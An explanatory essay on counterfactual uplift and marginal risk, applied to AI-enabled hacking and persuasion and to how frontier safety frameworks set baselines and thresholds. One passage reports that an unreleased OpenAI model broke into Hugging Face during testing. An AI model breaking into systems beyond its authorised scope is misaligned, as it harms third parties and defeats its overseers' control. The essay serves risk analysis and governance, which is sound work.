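# Counterfactual Uplift as a Test of Whether AI Hacking and Persuasion Skills Add Real Risk

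## What counterfactual uplift means

Counterfactual uplift is how much an AI system improves what a person or group can do, compared with the best alternatives available to them. Researchers, AI companies and governments use it to judge whether a model that can break into computers or change people's minds makes the world more dangerous. This is hardest to judge when people can already buy the dangerous service, because it is unclear how much an AI system that does the same work adds. For example, a criminal can rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and a state can hire writers to fill another country's social media with its views.

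Researchers and AI companies use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for experiments that give AI to some participants and withhold it from others, describes four of them. RAND, an American research institute, applies the word to any gain in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks in the real world. The AI company Anthropic uses it similarly, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but has not defined how to measure it. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for the improvement of one model over another, with no human in the comparison. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that a model "gives little uplift"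 without knowing what was compared.

The simplest comparison is a trial in which researchers give two groups the same task, but only one group a model, and call the difference in performance uplift. But if the control group also lacks a search engine, hacking software and a helpful colleague, it will do badly for reasons unrelated to the model, and the trial will overstate how much the model helped. A counterfactual comparison avoids this by removing only the AI and leaving the actor everything else.

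At least one AI company's safety framework measures uplift against what is already available. The framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses the same wording in its thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The hacking threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, someone with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of the subject. Even this wording may be too narrow, because a full comparison has to include the ransomware services that gangs rent out. These services are not research, and it is a stretch to call them publicly available tools, but a working criminal would turn to them if the AI were unavailable.

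The baseline is everything in the comparison case, meaning the tools, services, people and defences that would exist anyway. People disagree about whether it should also include the AI models already in circulation.

### From uplift to expected harm

Uplift is a change in what an actor can do, while marginal risk is the change in expected harm that an AI system causes relative to a stated baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses marginal risk to assess open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It considers how far a release "would increase or decrease a given risk" relative to alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. A model could make attackers more capable and still lower expected harm if defenders used it to repair their software faster than attackers used it to break in.

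Ordinary cases can also involve a great deal of uplift and no added risk. For example, an AI system might teach a student to write working malware when the student has no wish to attack anybody.

Total risk is all the expected harm in a field, regardless of how much of it AI adds. Safety rules in other industries have limited either total risk or added risk. American aviation regulators limit the total by capping the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that limits added risk, requiring only that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

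Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that marginal risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a small proportional increase in a very common crime can hurt more people than the doubling of a rare one.

The arithmetic connecting uplift to risk is short:

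**Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a slightly more detailed version to model nine kinds of cyberattack. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes per year, and they state the result as expected economic damage per year. They also name the ways AI could raise the total. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. "Volume uplift" is the same ratio for the total number of attempts. "Target uplift" is the ability to attack larger, richer and perhaps better-defended victims. They found no simple equation for target uplift.

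Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year. It works 5% of the time, and each success costs the victim $100,000.

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5% | $5 million | – |
| AI makes attackers more skilled | 1,000 | 6% | $6 million | $1 million |
| AI triples attempts, skill unchanged | 3,000 | 5% | $15 million | $10 million |
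| Both together | 3,000 | 6% | $18 million | $13 million |

In the third case the attackers are no better at their work than before, and AI adds ten times as much harm as in the second. To do that much damage through skill alone, it would have to lift the success rate from 5% to 15%. A researcher who compared success rates with and without AI would find no difference whatever in the $10 million case. (The last row comes to more than the sum of the two above it because the improved skill also applies to the extra attempts.)

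An AI system can be much worse than existing attackers and still add risk if it is cheap to run or available in large numbers. If it makes 5,000 additional attempts and only 1% succeed, that adds 50 victims and $5 million in losses, which doubles the harm. A lot of email fraud already works this way, with messages sent to a very large number of addresses because few of them succeed.

All this assumes that the extra attempts would not have happened without AI. If a gang stops renting ransomware, has an AI system write its own, and attacks the same 1,000 companies with the same results, then every attack involves AI but the marginal risk is zero. Koessler and colleagues borrow a test from the law, asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. A count of incidents in which criminals used AI does not measure this, because it includes some attacks that would have happened anyway.

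It also assumes that attempts can triple while everything else stays the same, which is unlikely. Easy victims run out, and defenders notice patterns and block them. Someone also has to negotiate the ransoms and launder the money, and easier malware production doesn't give that person more time. The bottleneck is the step or resource that limits how much harm an attacker can do, and AI that helps with a different step may change very little.

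Murray and colleagues offer some evidence for caution about volume. In none of their nine scenarios was the number of attempts per attacker the largest driver of the change in risk. Their estimators' reasons included a greater chance of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure. The evidence is thin, because most of the estimates came from a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts, and the researchers call their results illustrative. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, the model's figures for quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%, so the method may be weakest at estimating volume. The total number of attempts can also grow because new attackers join, even if no attacker makes more of them. When the researchers counted attackers and attempts together, the largest volume uplift appeared in two low-cost kinds of attack,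 where one would expect cheap labour to matter: amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and data theft by low-skilled criminals who buy their way in.

### What is already for sale

A would-be hacker can begin with an exploit framework, a package of ready-made code for attacking known software flaws. The best-known, Metasploit, is free, and security professionals use it every day to test their clients' networks. Other criminals sell stolen usernames and passwords, often harvested by malware on the victims' machines, or working access to a particular company's network. Ransomware developers maintain the program and lease it to "affiliates", who carry out the break-ins and pay the developers a subscription or a share of the ransom.

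In all these markets, the buyer does not need the skill he is buying. This makes some alarming demonstrations much weaker evidence of added risk. A novice who learns from a chatbot how to write ransomware has gained an ability, but he could already have paid to use better ransomware that came with customer support. His counterfactual uplift is whatever the AI gives him beyond that. It might be nothing, or it might be a lower price or freedom from having to deal with criminals who may cheat him or turn out to be the police.

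The markets for persuasion are older and mostly legal, and they worked without AI. Advertising platforms sell access to voters by age, place and interest. Campaigns pay canvassers or recruit volunteers to talk to people at the door or by phone. Influence operations, which are coordinated and usually disguised efforts to change what a public believes or does, also use hired labour. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to pose as Americans online in the years around the 2016 US election.

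AI's most likely contribution here is again lower cost and greater quantity, although claims about this often come without numbers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can force the user of a downloaded model to label its output, and concludes that this lowers the cost and widens the reach of large persuasion campaigns. That is plausible, but the paper gives no figure for either effect. Paid commenters' wages are only part of what a campaign spends. It also needs accounts that the platforms do not delete and an audience willing to listen.

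The formula fits persuasion less well than it fits crime. An attempt might be one message or one conversation, and a success might be a changed opinion or a changed vote. Harm per success also has no obvious dollar value. Murray and colleagues could express the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack in dollars because victims lose money, but there is no comparable figure for a voter who comes to believe something false. A good deal of persuasion, by machines or by people, does no harm.

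### Why these are hard cases

Koessler and colleagues separate risks that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI would create, such as systems that escape human control. When AI creates the risk, the baseline is zero and AI adds all of the expected harm, so the choice between marginal and total risk hardly matters.

People already hack and persuade others on an enormous scale, so the total risk can be high even when any one model adds little. A company or regulator that considers only the total risk may therefore reach the opposite decision from one that considers only the marginal risk, which is the part due to the model. For existing risks that AI worsens, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to use the marginal risk, though they concede that it is often unclear what the baseline should be.

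A large baseline is also hard to measure. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish very little, and that what they do reveal is mostly about attacks that worked. Companies hide breaches to protect their reputations, and they cannot report the ones they never noticed. Suppose researchers know only that the invented attack's ordinary success rate is between 4% and 6%. Expected harm without AI is then between $4 million and $6 million, and the $1 million that AI adds by improving skill would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. When a study in such a field reports no detectable effect, there may be no effect, or the baseline may be too uncertain to reveal one.

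One view, reflected in OpenAI's "net new" criterion, is that AI hacking and persuasion skills matter only to the extent that they exceed what attackers and propagandists can already get elsewhere. Critics argue that this comparison can hide danger, because the baseline can rise with each new model, and additions that each look small can add up to a large risk.

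## The case for counting only the risk AI adds

The case for counting only marginal risk is that restricting AI can prevent only harm that would not happen without it. If a gang would have emptied the same bank accounts without a chatbot, taking the chatbot away prevents none of the theft, and a regulator who blames AI for the loss will overestimate the benefit of restricting it. Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to open-weight models, arguing that a model adds very little risk if it merely repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

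Restrictions also do harm, much of it to legitimate users. A request to find the weak point in a piece of code might come from a thief or from the programmer who has to fix it, and a model that refuses one will often refuse the other. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what people gain from open-weight models. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study how it works inside. Few of these users could build a substitute, since training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Kapoor and colleagues admit, however, that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented, so the evidence for the benefits is limited too.

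Holders of this view also want protection to go to the real bottlenecks, where it does the most good. Someone who wants to start an epidemic can already read about pathogens online. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a lack of information may not be what stops him, and that stronger interventions may lie further along, such as controls on buying materials. A spam filter can block a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it, so a government worried about AI-written fraud might gain more from better filters than from models that refuse to write emails the fraudster can write himself. This argument is weaker where doing both is easy. A filter and a refusal can work together, though someone who counts only marginal risk would still want to know how much the refusal adds.

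### Six steps, tried on software flaws

Some of the same researchers had published a policy brief in December 2023. In it, they mainly asked people to judge open models relative to closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI. Their 2024 paper turned that request into a six-step method. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, GitHub or Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, and so had an interest in the answer. The method can also count against open models, however, as it does in one of the paper's examples.

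Their worked cybersecurity example is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out, because a lone hacker and a government have very different resources. Here the attackers could be individuals, small groups or states.

The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already automate the search for flaws. They can use Metasploit and fuzzing tools that feed a program unusual input until something breaks. They also have a natural advantage, since they need only one working flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. The analyst next describes the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything, run flaw-finding tools on their own code, and pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report problems.

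The analyst asks what open models add only at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using them to automate the search for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. Closed models were not clearly safer, either. ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted a known flaw in code the researchers showed them, which copied data without checking that it would fit. The owner of a closed model can watch for abuse, but would struggle to tell which users to stop, because plenty of people have innocent reasons to look for flaws.

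The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzing tool test more code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them. They also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

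The assumption about balance now looks the most doubtful. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra is a closed model, and defenders can use such models too, so this doesn't establish that open models now add a large risk. But it does mean that the 2024 analysis has to be redone before anyone reuses its verdict. The evidence at the fourth step was also thin from the start, because attackers publish so little that researchers would know of few cases even if misuse were common.

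The method can also reveal a large marginal risk in an old kind of harm. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of people made without their consent. Photoshop has long made such images possible, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 of them with simpler techniques. The researchers still found that open models added considerable risk, because users can adapt the models to depict a particular person with little skill and run many of them on a phone.

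Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their method as a complete rule for deciding what to release. It has no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk, and it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### What earlier misuse studies left out

The researchers also used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The hacking study, by Seger and colleagues (2023), described malware creation in broad terms, without identifying clear attackers or discussing how common such attacks already were. It gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident, and it did not compare these models with a web search or with a closed model that a user had tricked into helping.

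Musser (2023) gave evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues objected that distributing propaganda probably costs much more than writing it, and that Musser had not analysed the cost of distribution or whether the content works on real audiences. A study of personalised phishing emails similarly included no analysis of whether the protections in ordinary email services would stop them.

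The exception was a study of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. It estimated that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined. That estimate gives a baseline for checking later claims that AI has caused a surge.

Kapoor and colleagues picked one study per type of misuse, and a study could qualify without having tried to compare open models with anything else, so six out of seven falling short is not a failure rate for the whole field. They also acknowledge that the gaps do not make the earlier work wrong. An incomplete study leaves the marginal risk unknown, and that risk may be large. Most of these studies provide neither the evidence of marginal risk that a government might need before restricting a model nor the evidence of safety that a company might need before releasing one, so their practical effect depends on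 who has the burden of proof. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

### How the comparison became an entry rule

Kapoor and colleagues focused mainly on the release of open models. AI companies have since used a similar comparison at an earlier stage, to decide which dangers their safety policies should cover.

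Meta (2025) did so in its *Frontier AI Framework*, published that February. Joelle Pineau, one of Kapoor's co-authors, worked at Meta, but it is unclear whether the company took the idea from their paper. Meta's policy covered a risk only if it met four criteria. The outcome had to be catastrophic, and there had to be a plausible causal path to it. The risk also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources. Finally, the effects had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta wanted to avoid overestimating the risk from a capability just because a model had it, since that could lead it to hold back models that could do a lot of good.

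Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contained a very similar list, and OpenAI credited Meta in a footnote. This framework is OpenAI's policy for preparing for severe risks from its most advanced, or "frontier", models. The company tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
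- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** Nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources but without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

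OpenAI adds "measurable" to Meta's list. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar reasons for singling out certain risks, including a credible path to extreme harm and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

To decide whether an outcome is "net new", OpenAI asks whether people can already achieve it "as described", including "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A criminal could lock a hospital's files in 2021, so ransomware in one hospital is not net new. But a single amateur locking the files of 500 hospitals in a week for $1,000 would probably count as net new, even if every technique involved is old.

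Whether an outcome counts as new therefore depends heavily on how someone describes it. "Criminals steal data" and "a state spreads propaganda" are not new, but almost any outcome could be if the description includes a large enough scale or a low enough price. The criterion does not exclude cheap, plentiful attacks like those that did most of the damage in the earlier invented example, but it gives whoever writes the threat model a lot of discretion.

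OpenAI and Meta also differ on the baseline. OpenAI excludes frontier AI from the comparison and gives tools "available as of 2021" as its example of existing resources. An outcome therefore still counts as net new even if a rival's model has made it possible, although a separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release. Meta gave no date and did not exclude AI models from its "existing tools and resources", so its baseline could include them.

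### Different thresholds for different weapons

Once a company has listed a danger, it has to decide how capable a model must be before the policy requires action. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario. If so, and if Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. If a model gave attackers significant uplift but did not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would hold it back at least until it had reduced the risk. Meta could release a model that gave no significant uplift.

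Meta reasoned that each scenario is an essential part of the path to catastrophe, so if a model does not uniquely enable that part, it remains a barrier and the model cannot be used to cause the catastrophe. This does not hold if an attacker already has another way past the barrier, because the barrier is then gone even though the model does not uniquely enable anything. The net new criterion should exclude most such cases, but it would not help if two companies' models could each get the attacker past the barrier. Meta also conceded that nobody could yet measure uplift definitively, and it left the final assessment to senior staff.

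OpenAI has two levels. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and it requires safeguards before release. "Critical" means a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development as well. The thresholds for biology and hacking use quite different comparisons:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|
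| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give a novice meaningful help that enables him to create a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Existing bottlenecks, with no date |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |
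| Meta (2025), company networks | Automate a complete break-in to a fully patched, well-protected network | Much cheaper than black-market services, or fast |
| Meta (2025), unknown flaws | Find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average | Much cheaper than black-market services, or fast |

OpenAI's biology threshold nearly describes an experiment in which researchers give novices the tools of 2021, give some of them the model as well, and compare the results. The High threshold for hacking has no such control group. To apply it, OpenAI must know what currently limits attackers, which might be skilled labour, infrastructure or the difficulty of laundering money. It is also unclear whether a bottleneck still counts as "existing" after an earlier AI model has removed it.

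However, the hacking threshold has an advantage over the biology one. OpenAI is concerned that automation could greatly increase the volume of existing cyberattacks, an increase that a comparison of success rates would miss.

Meta's version applied the marginal-risk argument most literally, because it compared the model's cost with the price of hiring a criminal. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the two thresholds for hacking seemed very high. Both thresholds concern targets that follow good security practice, so a model that made it ten times cheaper to attack badly protected companies might not reach either one.

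Meta has since dropped the requirement that a model be the only way to carry out an attack. It announced the replacement policy, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario, which a model can do even if the attacker had other options. Meta still defines its weaponization thresholds by how much uplift a model provides.

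### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, but removed it in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

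The new framework leaves out persuasion because it covers risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI added that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and pointed to its work on standards and laws for identifying the origin of online content. It did not claim that AI persuasion fails the net new criterion. That would have been hard to argue, because in 2021 no propagandist could have held a million separate political conversations at once for the price of the computing time, though this does not establish whether those conversations would do severe harm.

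For each category it tracks, OpenAI tests new frontier models before release and must have adequate safeguards if a model reaches High. After the change, it no longer has to do either for persuasion. The company also created a set of "research categories" for capabilities that need more work but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and it moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, but not persuasion.

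Outside experts disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* in April 2025 that it looked like a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that its dangers are less well defined than those of a biological or chemical weapon.

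Kapoor and colleagues' objection to the disinformation study gives the anonymous researcher some support. If distribution is the bottleneck, OpenAI can't learn from a laboratory test of a model's arguments whether a campaign will reach anybody, but it might learn this by investigating real accounts. But terms of service bind only the people who use a company's own products, and investigators usually find a campaign after it has started. Measuring severity in deaths and dollars can also miss harms that many people would call severe. For example, a foreign government that used AI to swing a close election might kill nobody and cause no economic damage that anyone could calculate.

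### Manipulation on other lists

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The threshold refers to additional expected harm on a severe scale, so a company can count only the harm that AI adds and still decide to include manipulation in its framework.

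The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies following its safety chapter have to assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

That obligation brought harmful manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. OpenAI wrote its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of the European code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The new framework accompanies the Preparedness Framework but sets a much lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One of the new framework's four categories is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines to include influence operations and election interference.

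For the other three categories, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability. In hacking, a Tier 1 model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known attack methods. The Tier 2 definition includes the earlier language about bottlenecks and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 is the same as the Critical threshold. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons keeps the 2021 baseline. For loss of control, OpenAI mostly compares the model with human experts and describes most of those tiers as exploratory.

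Manipulation is now on one of OpenAI's lists, but it has no tiers, and OpenAI has not committed to act at any level of persuasive skill. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and does not yet estimate the severity and probability of harm from manipulation, although it does so for the other categories. It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand, much the same position it took in 2025.

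The criteria in the Preparedness Framework may change too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework's Critical threshold to classify Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new practices, including a requirement for stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. The company does not appear to have published a new version of the framework, so it is unclear whether it will keep the "net new" criterion. According to Constantin, one of the two events that prompted the rewrite occurred when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. The net new criterion offers little guidance when the AI itself is the attacker, because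 it compares what an attacker can do with and without frontier AI.

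## The case against: moving baselines and risks that accumulate

Critics of the counterfactual uplift test object that it lets AI companies use one another as an excuse. If five companies each sell a model that helps criminals break into hospital computer systems, each can say that its own model adds little risk, since the criminals would otherwise use one of the other four. All five companies may be right, even though criminals are still using their models to break into hospital systems.

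Some of the critics' arguments apply to any test that measures only what one model adds. Others apply only when the baseline moves, so that a model that looked dangerous last year counts as part of normal conditions this year. A company can answer only the second kind by changing its baseline.

### Other people's recklessness

Regulators in other industries rarely excuse a danger because somebody else is causing a similar one. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they object to companies using competitors' models as the baseline.

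Williams and colleagues found one partial exception. Where several laboratories already work with a virus, people in biosecurity sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk, while work on a new pathogen would create a new risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so an outsider can decide that enough of them are already doing the work. Williams and colleagues note that frontier AI has no comparable oversight.

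Courts also sometimes reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a case in which the but-for test fails: a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at their mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

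Someone who counts only marginal risk can accept that verdict, because a court assigns blame for past harm, while a company or regulator wants to know which restriction would prevent harm. Masks at one mine out of five would not have saved this worker, but a government can require them at all five. So what counts as unavoidable depends on who is deciding. A single AI company has to take its rivals' models more or less as given, but a government that regulates all the companies doesn't have to.

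Critics say the test discourages coordination, because companies that treat their rivals' models as part of the background have less reason to seek an agreement that would restrict everyone. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in counting models that competitors are expected to release, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. This objection is strong when the baseline consists of rivals' models but weak when it consists of ordinary criminal services, because no agreement among AI companies could close the ransomware market.

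### When every company adds nothing

Some critics also argue that because there are perhaps three to ten leading AI developers, each one's share of the risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. In their view, if the total is a serious chance of catastrophe, even a tenth of it is far too much for one company to impose on everyone else.

The reply is that harm can be overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of releasing a model that causes a particular catastrophe. The risk is 50% with one company, 75% with two, and 87.5% with three. The third company adds only 12.5 percentage points because, in three quarters of the cases where its model would cause the catastrophe, another company's model would cause it anyway.

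The critics have to concede that dividing the total risk by the number of companies gives roughly the right answer only when the risks are small. If each company's risk is 1%, the three together create a risk of 2.97%, and the third company adds 0.98 percentage points, nearly a third of the total. The division also fails when the risks are correlated, which they probably are, since the companies build their models by similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

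However, the concession exposes a weakness in the marginal test. Suppose the dangerous flaw is either in all three models or in none, with a 50% chance of each. Withdrawing any one model would leave the risk at 50%, so each company could honestly report zero marginal risk even though the total is 50%. If each company instead compared its model with a world in which none of the three existed, all three would report 50%.

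### Two baselines, three verdicts

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names these two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by including only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews AI developers' safety policies and concludes that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

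The choice of baseline can decide which safeguards a model gets. Suppose an AI company's new model would let a criminal gang on a fixed budget break into 50 companies a year. The AI company's policy requires the strongest safeguards for a model that at least doubles what the gang could do otherwise, lighter safeguards for one that adds more than 10%, and none for anything less.

| Invented baseline | Break-ins a year without the new model | With it | Increase | Verdict |
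|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10 | 50 | 400% | Strongest safeguards |
| Today's best open-weight model | 40 | 50 | 25% | Lighter safeguards |
| A rival's newest model | 49 | 50 | 2% | No safeguards |

The model is the same in every row. The last row assumes the gang can get the rival's model to help. If the rival's safeguards stop most such requests, the gang would do worse than 49 without the new model, and the true increase would be larger than 2%.

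Real policies differ in much the same way. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, compares a model with available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". Amazon's framework from the same year refers to public research and "existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues think this might include other models, but the wording is unclear.

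An open-weight baseline moves quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. With that lag, the 25% that the invented model adds in the second row would disappear within about half a year, even if the model and the harm it can do stayed the same. A company that reassessed the model then would find no marginal risk. The estimate covers only two models and one kind of task, and the gap could widen or close.

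This movement is partly legitimate. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so after seven months a restriction on an equally capable closed model may prevent very little hacking. There is still a reason to restrict a new model at the start, because the gap gives defenders some months to find and repair flaws before the same skill is free to everyone. An assessment that only looked ahead to the next open-weight release would miss that benefit.

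The obvious remedy is to fix the date of the baseline, as OpenAI did with 2021, so that a rival's release cannot make a dangerous model count as harmless. But a fixed baseline doesn't show well how much harm a restriction would prevent, which is the question Kapoor and colleagues started from. A model slightly weaker than one anybody can download for free would still appear to add a great deal of risk compared with the tools of 2021, even though withholding it would achieve almost nothing. The comparison also becomes more speculative each year, because defenders have changed their methods since 2021 and criminals would have changed theirs even without AI.

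A pre-AI baseline helps a government see how much risk AI has added overall, while an open-weight baseline helps a company estimate what its own restraint would achieve this year. A policy that uses only the open-weight baseline can miss a large increase in risk.

### Ten small steps

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* warns mainly that every model may look safe compared with the one before it while the combined risk becomes unacceptable, because the increases compound. Suppose a type of crime causes $100 million of expected harm a year without AI, and the rule is that no model may raise expected harm by more than 10% over the previous one. If ten models appear in turn and each raises it by 5%, all ten pass, but expected harm reaches about $163 million a year.

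| Invented series | Expected harm | Added over the previous model | Added over the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $105.0 million | 5% ($5.0 million) | 5% |
| Second model | $110.3 million | 5% ($5.3 million) | 10.3% |
| Fifth model | $127.6 million | 5% ($6.1 million) | 27.6% |
| Tenth model | $162.9 million | 5% ($7.8 million) | 62.9% |

All ten models pass, and expected harm has risen by about 63%. A company that had gone straight from the first baseline to the tenth model would have failed the test badly. Any increase can pass if the developer divides it into small enough steps, even unintentionally. AI companies release models frequently for commercial reasons, and evaluators sometimes compare a new model with the same company's previous one, as the UK institute did with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

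This invented series shows that harm can rise a lot even when a string of assessments is favourable. It doesn't establish that harm from hacking has risen this way. Some models may add nothing because something else limits attackers, and others may help defenders enough to reduce the total.

Poor measurement makes the problem worse. If researchers can estimate the harm from a crime only to within 20%, they cannot detect any one of these 5% steps. Ten studies in a row might accurately report no measurable effect. The total increase would be detectable only if someone compared the tenth model with the original baseline.

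A fixed baseline deals with this objection well, as does a fixed level of capability. The second model in the table already exceeds the 10% limit when measured against the world without AI. OpenAI's biology threshold compares each model with 2021, so small steps across releases eventually add up to cross it. Its High threshold for hacking gives less protection, because it refers to "existing bottlenecks" without fixing a date.

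Stating increases in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues advise, does not solve the problem. A limit of $10 million per model would have let through all ten models in the table, because the largest step is $7.8 million. Absolute figures do at least show that the steps are growing, which is hard to see when each is reported as 5%.

Another possible answer is to limit the increase per year, so that a company gains nothing from more frequent releases. Koessler and colleagues point out that safety limits need a stated period. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. They suggest that twelve months might suit AI, though a plot to build a biological weapon could take longer. The European transport principle, which Williams and colleagues cite, is stricter. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which would have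 stopped the series at the first model.

A yearly limit on each company still does not account for the number of companies. Suppose five companies release one model each, and each model adds 8% to the harm that existed before AI. One writes better phishing messages, another finds flaws in software, and the rest help with other steps, so their effects do not overlap. Every model passes a 10% limit, even against a fixed pre-AI baseline, but together they add 40%. If all five were interchangeable, the total might be only 8%, because a gang with one model would gain nothing from the other four.

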